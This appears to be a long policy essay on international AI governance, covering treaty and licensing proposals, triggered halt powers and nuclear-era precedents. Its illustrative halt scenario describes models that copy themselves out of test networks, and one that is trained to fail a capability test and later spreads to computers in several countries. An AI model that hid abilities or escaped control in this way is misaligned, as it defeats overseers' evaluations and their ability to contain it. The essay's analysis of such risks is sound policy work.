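People who think the world should not wait for a catastrophe disagree widely about what to do instead. Chesterman and Hall, whose proposed agency would not license every model, both served on the UN's AI advisory body. They were responding partly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had proposed a US-led forum without mentioning the UN. Their main reason for acting quickly is that building safeguards before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. This assumes the damage can be repaired, so their case does not depend on irreversibility. It also helps explain why they can accept a fairly weak agency. Shared standards and incident reports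 might prevent many ordinary disasters, but an agency that cannot stop anyone is unlikely to be adequate in the sense of step 4.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson had already backed an international AI safety body through The Elders, a group of former leaders that first called for one in May 2023. The comparison makes international control seem more realistic, but it gives less support to the claim that states can act in advance. Nuclear weapons, poison gas and epidemics had all killed many people before states built the institutions that now deal with them.

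In July 2026 a group that included the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but slowly and in the open, disclosing everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their work.

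In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose designing chips, supply chains and laws so that large training runs can be paused. They prefer controlling computing power to relying on tests of finished models, because a test for known dangers can miss an unknown one.

The best-known call for a ban that summer was *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), which Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, published in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026. Miotti gives a further reason for acting early. Inspection is practical while AI depends on huge data centres, but within a few years superintelligence might need so little equipment that nobody could monitor it. A shock after that point could give governments the will to ban superintelligence but no way to enforce the ban.

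Miotti compares the proposed treaty with nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought impossible, and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But states agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and fear of retaliation may explain the absence of nuclear war better than the non-proliferation treaty does.

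### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the most detailed proposal for a halt. They reject licensing as the main solution because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a licensing agency would have no sound basis for approving anything. Their proposed treaty would instead stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had solved this problem, which might take decades.

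The United States and China would lead the arrangement and make up its first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes powers on every upper rung of the ladder:

| Power | What the draft treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Continuous monitoring of every site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspections at short notice |
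| License | Approval and monitoring of training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| Halt | A ban on larger runs, and authority to pause a smaller one that looks alarming |
| Penalise | Sanctions, visa bans, loss of chips and, as a last resort, cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence |

The limits are very low. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is one hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and less than the estimated amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. People could continue to use existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the ceiling. The treaty would also ban using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train an existing model further.

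Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the treaty would also restrict research, including research into more efficient chips and methods that greatly reduce the computation a powerful model needs. Verification would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as on counting chips. Medical diagnosis and other narrow uses of AI would remain legal.

The draft treaty guards better against outdated rules than against capture. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. But China and the United States could each veto any decision, so the Council could not easily find either in breach, and other countries would have no vote at first. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty could leak sensitive information, create some openings for authoritarian rule and give up America's lead,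 but they think the present race is more dangerous. They also argue that one country cannot solve the problem alone, since they estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause.

The provision on military force is the hardest to accept. It would require states to try other means first, except in an emergency, and to explain their reasons publicly. Still, a government could mistake a legitimate data centre for a secret project and attack it. The treaty would reduce one catastrophic risk by accepting some added risk of war, a trade-off that makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is both likely and very dangerous.

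### The objection that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is dangerous in this way. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity, which changed the world over decades as factories reorganised their buildings and working methods around it. They argue that AI methods improve faster than developers can turn them into products, and that organisations take even longer to change how they work to use them. A model may improve in months, but a hospital or power company has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators before trusting it with anything important.

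If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the third premise is probably false. An unreliable system would cause small failures in unimportant jobs long before anyone gave it control of something vital. People would learn from those failures, and institutions could keep improving by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people control what it has access to, and they expect this control to make up much of future human work.

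They therefore favour resilience, making society better able to absorb and recover from harm through measures such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If one of the few permitted systems failed, the damage could spread everywhere at once. Resilience is also politically easier than a treaty, because a country can improve its own defences without anyone else's consent.

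Defenders of early powers can reply that some dangers do not depend on adoption by hospitals or power companies. Criminals can use a model for hacking without a regulator's approval, and a system that escaped from a laboratory could do harm without having any customers. AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But if it is roughly right, slow change in the wider economy offers little protection against rapid change inside a few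 companies.

The evidence on judgement gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. If people still have to choose what to research, AI may speed up the work without taking it over, which would give institutions more time to adapt. But models have improved so quickly on tasks with checkable answers that it would be unwise to rely on this shortfall lasting.

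The two sides disagree most about whether an AI system could do irreversible harm before people had widely trusted it. Many supporters of a treaty would welcome resilience, which is a good answer to a disaster society can recover from but not to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction too speculative to justify drastic restrictions, while Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of it would be unacceptable. More data on how fast businesses adopt AI would not settle that disagreement.

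### Need and political will

Even if the irreversibility argument is sound, that is no reason to expect governments to grant the powers it would justify. Leicht could accept all of its premises and still think a treaty is nearly impossible.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. Kokotajlo, another supporter, told Axios that it was worth recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably would not listen. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of verification methods. It also lists "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the developments that might lead governments to act quickly. Like Leicht and Chatham House, MIRI wants proposals ready before such an opportunity comes.

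## The view that powers should be agreed now and activated later

Governments could settle now what an international AI agency may do, what would activate its powers and what would end them, and leave the powers unused until they are activated. This is an alternative to creating a powerful agency today or improvising one during a disaster. Supporters accept Leicht's point that strong powers are very hard to get at present, but hope that states will agree more readily to a power they may never face. If a government sees a one in five chance that a halt will ever apply to its companies, the expected cost is a fifth of that of an immediate halt.

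### Four designs

In the simplest design, diplomats agree on a draft treaty before a crisis, and leaders start from that draft when a crisis changes their minds. Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments wanted it. For AI, the drafters would first settle the treaty's scope and main obligations, then divide the text into modules, so that leaders facing a biological attack could adopt the part on biology without reopening arguments about finance. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible, because new ones take time to build.

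Kigali was an easier case than AI because it amended the Montreal Protocol, a working treaty that already had a procedure for tightening its controls. Chatham House would also let drafters put off the hardest questions about enforcement, shared costs and limits on sovereignty until states approve the treaty. AI diplomacy is stuck on those questions, so a draft that leaves them open may save less time than it appears to.

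A framework convention gets signatures early by asking for less. States first sign a treaty containing shared aims, principles and a regular conference of members, and then negotiate separate protocols that contain the real obligations. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose starting with a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems by risk:

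- Systems with negligible risk would need no common international rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Riskier but still tolerable systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, so that companies and countries did not cut corners to beat each other.
- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved.

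Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the convention and this protocol as soon as possible, so only the later protocols would wait. The design's weakness is that states must consent to each protocol separately. States signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and five years later added binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed but never ratified.

With a trigger, states consent once, in advance, to a treaty that defines a condition, names who decides whether it has occurred, and specifies which power then begins. Bank regulators adopted something similar after the 2008 financial crisis. They score the world's most important banks, and a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe. The scores depend largely on things accountants can measure, such as a bank's size,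 which are much easier to measure than a dangerous ability in an AI model. Triggers often come with a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless states renew it.

A coalition can begin with whichever states are willing. The founders adopt rules and admit any state that meets them. To attract outsiders, they offer benefits such as access to chips or to a shared laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest this route for their safety protocol, but they want the protocol to cover every country eventually, because a single outsider could build what the members had banned. A coalition without the United States and China would supervise few frontier developers, although the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have some leverage through their place in the chip supply chain. Late joiners would have to accept rules they had not written. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that rich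 countries dominated the banking reforms after 2008, and poorer countries had little say in them.

### Chatham House's recommendations

Chatham House borrows from several of these designs but leaves most of the hard power with national governments. It bases its case for preparing partly on the WannaCry attack of May 2017, when malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed its own crisis response afterwards, but the attack led to very little international governance, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, central banks and finance ministries already existed and could act at once.

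Modular agreements would include red lines, which are AI risks that governments had agreed beforehand were unacceptable. Crossing a red line would activate a particular procedure. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, this would activate a procedure for reporting the threat. International organisations could prepare some procedures without waiting for a treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

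National AI safety and security institutes would get a formal role in crises as well as in research. Their international network could host rapid-response teams, probably beginning with allies that already share intelligence. Each government would also draft emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to limits that courts could enforce.

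Diplomatic back-channels would help because formal meetings are too slow for an emergency. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose. Chatham House also wants companies to build shutdown switches into their systems, and officials to rehearse crises.

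Most of these measures look cheap and useful even if no treaty follows, but they would mainly help governments to talk, learn and act at home. None would let an international body stop a training run in a country that objected. Chatham House thinks binding global action to keep autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is decades away at best.

### An illustration: a 90-day halt

A stronger version might combine a right to inspect now with a power to halt later. The design below is a hypothetical example.

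Suppose 40 states, including the United States and China, set up an agency and elect a council of 15 members. From the first day, its inspectors may enter large data centres and test frontier models. The agency can halt training only after a finding that, in at least three of ten trials, a model copied itself out of a closed test network without human help and kept running elsewhere.

| Day | What happens | Who decides |
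|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors make the finding and freeze work on that model for up to ten days | The chief inspector |
| 7 | A different team repeats the test and either confirms the finding or ends the freeze | Nine outside experts, of whom six must agree to confirm |
| 10 | A halt begins on all training runs at least as large as that model's, unless ten council members vote against it | The council, with no vetoes |
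| 24 | The developer wins or loses its appeal | Three judges |
| 60 | A report explains whether developers now have adequate safeguards | The outside experts |
| 100 | The halt ends, unless ten council members vote to extend it once for another 90 days | The council |

The halt would apply to every developer, including military ones. If the council were divided, the halt would still begin on day 10 and end on day 100. The power itself would expire after five years unless the member states renewed it.

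A technician might cause a false alarm by leaving a password in the test network. If the second team noticed the mistake, the freeze would end on day 7 and one developer would have lost a week. If it did not, the halt would begin on day 10 and last until the judges overturned it on day 24. A developer with 100,000 idle chips, each costing $2 an hour, would lose $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in those two weeks. A full 90 days would cost it $432 million, not counting lost sales. The largest companies could afford that, but other developers would have stopped work too, and the agency might lose much of its political support after a second false alarm.

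The test could also miss a dangerous ability. Suppose the model can copy itself but does badly in the test, perhaps because its developer trained it to fail or because the inspectors did not find the instructions that bring out the ability. The council then has nothing to vote on, and the developer lawfully releases the model. Four months later, engineers find copies running on computers in several countries. Inspectors repeat the test with better methods and find that the model can copy itself. The halt begins ten days later, but stopping new training runs does not remove the existing copies.

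The treaty could guard against this by letting the council order a halt without a finding if, say, 12 of its 15 members agreed. That would cover dangers nobody had thought to define, but it would also restore some of the discretion the trigger was meant to remove, and with it the risk that a group of governments would use the power against a rival.

Even a correct halt would give developers little time. Ninety days is less than the 3.6 months that the time horizons of AI models take to double, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Developers might fix a specific fault during the halt, but they would be unlikely to solve the general problem of controlling very capable systems.

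### The UN forces that never existed

States have agreed on dormant powers before, and the UN Charter of 1945 contains one of the most ambitious. In Article 43, all members agreed to make armed forces available to the Security Council when it called for them. The Charter left their numbers, locations and readiness to special agreements, which the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible" and each state would then have to ratify. The Council never concluded any of these agreements (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*).

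In 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' military chiefs or their representatives, to work out a plan. According to the United Nations, the Committee's report the next year contained some articles that all five delegations accepted and competing proposals for others. One dispute was over whether the permanent members should contribute equal forces, as the Soviet Union wanted. The Cold War ended any real chance of agreement. The Committee still meets, but it has never formally helped the Council command any forces.

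States did not revive the plan in later crises. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950 and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council turned to coalitions of willing states instead. Those coalitions did much of what Article 43 was meant to do, but the Council depended each time on which states chose to take part.

Article 43 shows a risk of framework conventions in particular. Members accepted the principle in a binding treaty, just after the deadliest war in history, and still could not agree on the details. The Charter had no default terms that would take effect if the talks failed. Levin argues that the Council could still open negotiations through a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. States would still have to sign and ratify the results.

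### Special inspections in North Korea

The IAEA's power to carry out special inspections was already in force. Under its agreements with states, it can use these inspections to ask for information and access beyond its routine visits. North Korea accepted such an agreement in April 1992 and declared a small quantity of plutonium the following month.

A year later, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council what had gone wrong (IAEA, 1993). Samples of plutonium and nuclear waste did not match, which suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times, not once as it claimed. Inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. Satellite pictures showed that one building had a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping, and that somebody had covered a probable waste site with earth and trees.

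Blix formally requested access to both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT to defend its supreme interests. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its agreement on 1 April and referred the matter to the Security Council. On 11 May, 91 days after the request, the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea described the resolution as a "grave encroachment" on its sovereignty and was still refusing special inspections that summer, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993).

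In 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency never had a complete picture of the country's nuclear activities. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The trigger worked well. Inspectors noticed the discrepancy within months, and the board backed their request without a vote. Activation failed because North Korea controlled access to the sites and the Security Council had not agreed in advance what would follow a refusal. Inspectors of AI might also have less time. Blix estimated that extracting a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is very hard to hide. A developer could delete a model or move it abroad within hours.

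### The return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came much closer to automatic activation. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant could start a "snapback" by reporting significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto, because a permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution but had no way to veto their return.

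Britain, France and Germany gave notice of the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. Russia and China later tried to gain more time but also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

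Snapback succeeded at the stage where Article 43 had failed because the sanctions were already written, one participant could start the process, and a deadlocked Council could not stop it. These features matter because a power that needs many approvals can easily fail to get one of them. If activation takes five independent decisions, each with an 80 per cent chance of going the right way, the power will take effect only about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33).

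Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. They argue that the Europeans skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, which could have taken about 50 days. The three European governments had begun that procedure in 2020, but the commission responsible never met on it, according to Sedehi. A treaty on AI could avoid this kind of argument by stating exactly which steps a complainant must complete and what happens if another party will not take part.

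Activating the sanctions worked much better than administering them has. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop it from listing a company or dealing with a violation. In June 2026 an American diplomat complained that two members were blocking the committee's regular report, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The Council never approved the experts meant to monitor compliance. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

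The sanctions still give willing governments a legal basis for freezing assets and stopping arms deals. France has said it will study how to enforce them, and one option is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that several countries formed after Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. So the snapback was a partial success despite the vetoes. But it has not restored inspectors' ability to verify Iran's uranium stockpile, which they have lacked since Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran responded to the returning sanctions by moving to suspend a new inspection agreement.

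The deal's expiry date also caused trouble. The power to restore sanctions would have lapsed in October 2025, so the Europeans had a strong reason to use it before then. Russia now argues that the whole arrangement ended on 18 October, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). A sunset clause in an AI treaty should therefore specify whether a halt already under way continues after the power used to impose it expires. Such a clause could also encourage states to act on doubtful evidence just before the deadline.

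### Blocked, gamed or late

In the illustration, no single state could veto a halt, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed penalties for North Korea's refusal. The agency would still need the governments that control the data centres to carry it out. If one refused, the agency could cut off its supply of advanced chips, as in Belfield's scheme, but the chips already installed would keep working. Hardware that needed regular authorisation to run would put more pressure on a reluctant government. It would also give whoever issued the authorisations a great deal of power, and a government that expected to resist a halt would probably not agree to install it.

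Delaying a power would also not spare states most of the immediate loss of sovereignty, because inspectors would need access from the beginning to watch for the trigger. That access may be the hardest part of the bargain for Washington and Beijing to accept. Leicht's objection to early powers therefore applies to this design too, although less strongly to a treaty text that is drafted and set aside.

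Triggers also change how developers and governments behave. A developer could hold a model just below the threshold on the official test while improving its related abilities, or split a project between countries so that no inspector saw all of it. Governments might report a rival's model on weak evidence to slow the rival down. Secret tests that changed often would make cheating harder, but developers would then struggle to know in advance what the rule required.

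A military laboratory could cross the threshold without telling anyone, and so could a company that used a powerful model internally for months before inspectors examined it. Inspectors would find out sooner if rules required them to test models during training as well as before release, but they would also need more frequent access to a developer's most valuable secrets.

The timing problem remains even if everyone is honest. Suppose inspectors test each developer's models every three months and starting a halt takes another ten days. A model that fell just short of the threshold at one test could improve for about 3.3 months before a halt began. If the tested ability grew as fast as time horizons do, doubling every 3.6 months, it would multiply by about 1.9 in that time. The treaty would then need a trigger at roughly half the level its members considered dangerous, and lower still if the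 tests were unreliable.

Nobody knows where that dangerous level is, so cautious negotiators would want to set the trigger well below it. A low trigger would cause more false alarms, and existing models might exceed it on the day the treaty took effect. In that case, the power to halt AI development would be active from the start, which states had hoped to avoid by making it conditional.

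## Do states accept strong international powers only after disasters?

Much of the case against seeking strong powers now is based on history. Those who make this case point to treaties that followed accidents, wars and financial collapses, and infer that governments will not hand over authority while things are going well.

The claim that states accept strong international powers after disasters could mean that disasters are necessary or that they are usually sufficient. A single grant of strong powers in calm times would refute the first version, while disasters after which governments did very little count against the second. Sceptics who call it hopeless to seek strong powers before a crisis assume that disasters are necessary. People who plan to wait for an AI crisis and then act assume that disasters are fairly effective at getting states to accept such powers.

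In the table below, a shock is an event in the ten years before the agreement that did great harm or exposed a serious failure of existing controls. Near misses do not count. The last column uses the ladder of powers and includes only authority given to an international body.

| Case | Preceding shock | Delay | Power granted | Strong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | 10 months to the proposal | None, because the plan failed | No |
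| IAEA founded, 1957 | None | – | Inspection where a state had agreed to it | Partly |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | – | Members may inspect each other's bases | Partly |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None | – | Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | None | – | IAEA inspection in states without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | Reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty | Safety reviews by invitation | No |
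| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Reactor accident, 1986 | 5 months | Duty to report accidents that may affect other countries | Borderline |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | 28 months | Cuts that members can tighten by vote; trade bans on outsiders | Partly |
| US–Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | None | – | Each side may inspect the other's sites | Partly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Iraq's gas attack on Halabja, 1988 | Nearly 5 years | Inspection of declared sites and, on demand, of others | Yes |
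| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | None | – | Ban on use and transfer | No |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, 1991 | 6 years | Inspection of undeclared sites | Yes |
| Financial Stability Board, 2009, and Basel III, 2010 | Financial crisis, 2008 | 7 and 27 months | Shared standards and reviews | No |
| Fukushima | Reactor accident, 2011 | 6 months | Non-binding action plan | No |
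| WannaCry | Cyberattack, 2017 | No treaty | None | No |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19, from 2020 | Over 5 years | Binding duties without enforcement | No |

### The Baruch Plan

In August 1945, atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in two Japanese cities. In 1946 the United States proposed what was probably the most powerful international agency any major government has ever officially supported, but the plan still failed within a year.

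The early diplomacy went surprisingly well. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. But according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, it insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

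Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, then chaired a committee to work out the American position. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, concluded that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would constantly have to distinguish peaceful work from the early stages of building a bomb. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, so that anyone else running one would clearly be breaking the rules. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the Authority would have spread its plants among many countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no state would have been far behind the others.

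President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch left more of the mining to private companies and added penalties, which Acheson's committee had avoided because it did not want to suggest that it distrusted Moscow. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech of 14 June, covers every upper rung of the ladder of powers:

- The Authority would own or manage all atomic activity that might endanger world security, and only it could do research on atomic explosives.
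- It would inspect and license everything else, including research reactors.
- States that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

In return, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the whole system was working. The plan would take effect in stages, starting with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets early, while the United States gave up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could have withdrawn halfway through and lost little.

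Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have lost its only atomic advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Moscow shifted its position slightly that autumn. A scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that his approval does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve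 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

In August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, Stalin started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Americans were sending soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

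Hiroshima changed what was politically possible, because a year earlier no government would have offered to put its most powerful weapon under international ownership. It also showed Stalin the power of a weapon he lacked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that one lesson researchers draw for AI is that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. If the United States proposed halting frontier AI while American companies were ahead, Beijing could easily suspect it of trying to lock in that lead, however bad the disaster that prompted the proposal.

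### How nuclear inspectors gained access

Nuclear inspection came later and more gradually. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It was far weaker than Baruch's Authority. It owned no mines or bombs, and its inspectors could visit only where a state had agreed, usually in return for nuclear supplies or assistance.

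The NPT of 1968 made IAEA inspection a strong power by requiring each member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear material. By March 2022, 178 states had such inspection agreements in force, according to the Arms Control Association. No nuclear disaster had occurred in the ten years before the treaty, so the NPT is the clearest exception to the claim that states accept strong international powers only after a disaster.

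The treaty's terms explain much of its success. The five recognised nuclear powers need not accept inspections, although all five allow them at selected civilian sites. According to one view Hatz reports, the treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting them. The two strongest states were thus mostly agreeing to restrain others. The other members still made real concessions. Sweden and Switzerland had both studied building a bomb, and West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets.

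In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council imposed much wider inspections, which uncovered a large secret weapons programme. The discovery was a shock because Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. Those earlier inspections had covered only the sites that Iraq declared.

The IAEA began tightening its methods in 1992. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures it wanted, such as testing dust inside declared plants for traces of undeclared work, but others needed new legal authority. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes how a committee with delegates from 61 states went through a draft protocol article by article in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997. Governments wanted strict confidentiality and respect for their constitutions, and several countries with large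 nuclear industries resisted parts of the text. The agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

A state that adopts the Additional Protocol must let inspectors visit any location, declared or not, to resolve questions about its nuclear activities. It must also report far more about its research and trade, and issue inspectors' visas within a month. But each state decides whether to adopt it. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the protocol and the older kind of safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

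The Additional Protocol is the best example of a shock leading to strong powers, but it offers limited reassurance to anyone relying on an AI crisis to produce them. The reform took six years, even though the treaty, the agency and the trained inspectors already existed. The shock was also the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons program before it had built a bomb, rather than a catastrophe.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a less clear example. Iraq had used poison gas repeatedly in its war with Iran, and in 1988 its gas attack on the town of Halabja killed thousands of Kurdish civilians. Under the convention, inspectors visit declared sites, and any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another site in a member's territory, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The same rules bind the United States,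 Russia and China. However, diplomats had been negotiating since before the Halabja attack, and by the early 1990s Washington and Moscow had little military use for gas. The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much as the shock of Iraq's attacks.

### Shocks that led to weaker agreements or none

Chernobyl is the example people cite most often. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the world found out two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Moscow gave a full account only in late August. In September, states adopted two conventions, one on notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help.

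The Option Space, an online publication on AI geopolitics, argues that this would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member and trusted the agency more than it would have trusted a conference called by Western governments. The agency also employed nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty.

States agreed quickly to the two conventions that followed Chernobyl, partly because they required little. They filled an obvious gap, since no rule had obliged Moscow to warn its neighbours, but neither gave anyone the right to inspect a reactor or shut one down. Under a further convention on nuclear safety, adopted in 1994, members report on their own safety and review each other's reports, so even the worst nuclear accident in history produced no international authority that could close a dangerous plant.

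The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced no treaty. About 140,000 people left the area, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but foreign governments mostly collected information and reviewed their own plants. The Option Space attributes this to the lack of harm outside the United States, where regulators could fix the problems themselves. From 1982 the IAEA offered expert safety reviews, but only when a government invited them.

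The accident did have a delayed effect abroad. American power companies set up an institute to inspect and compare their plants, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. An AI incident that changes little at first could similarly produce methods that governments or companies adopt after a worse one.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to upgrade old reactors. The United States and other governments resisted, and in 2015 states adopted a declaration instead. The IAEA was larger and more experienced in 2011 than in 1986, which makes it harder to credit the agency with how quickly states acted after Chernobyl.

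After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up the Financial Stability Board. Central bankers and regulators then agreed Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Neither the board nor the committee behind Basel III can legally compel a country to do anything. Yet most major financial centres follow the rules, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. They attribute the quick response partly to all the large economies facing the same bank failures at the same time.

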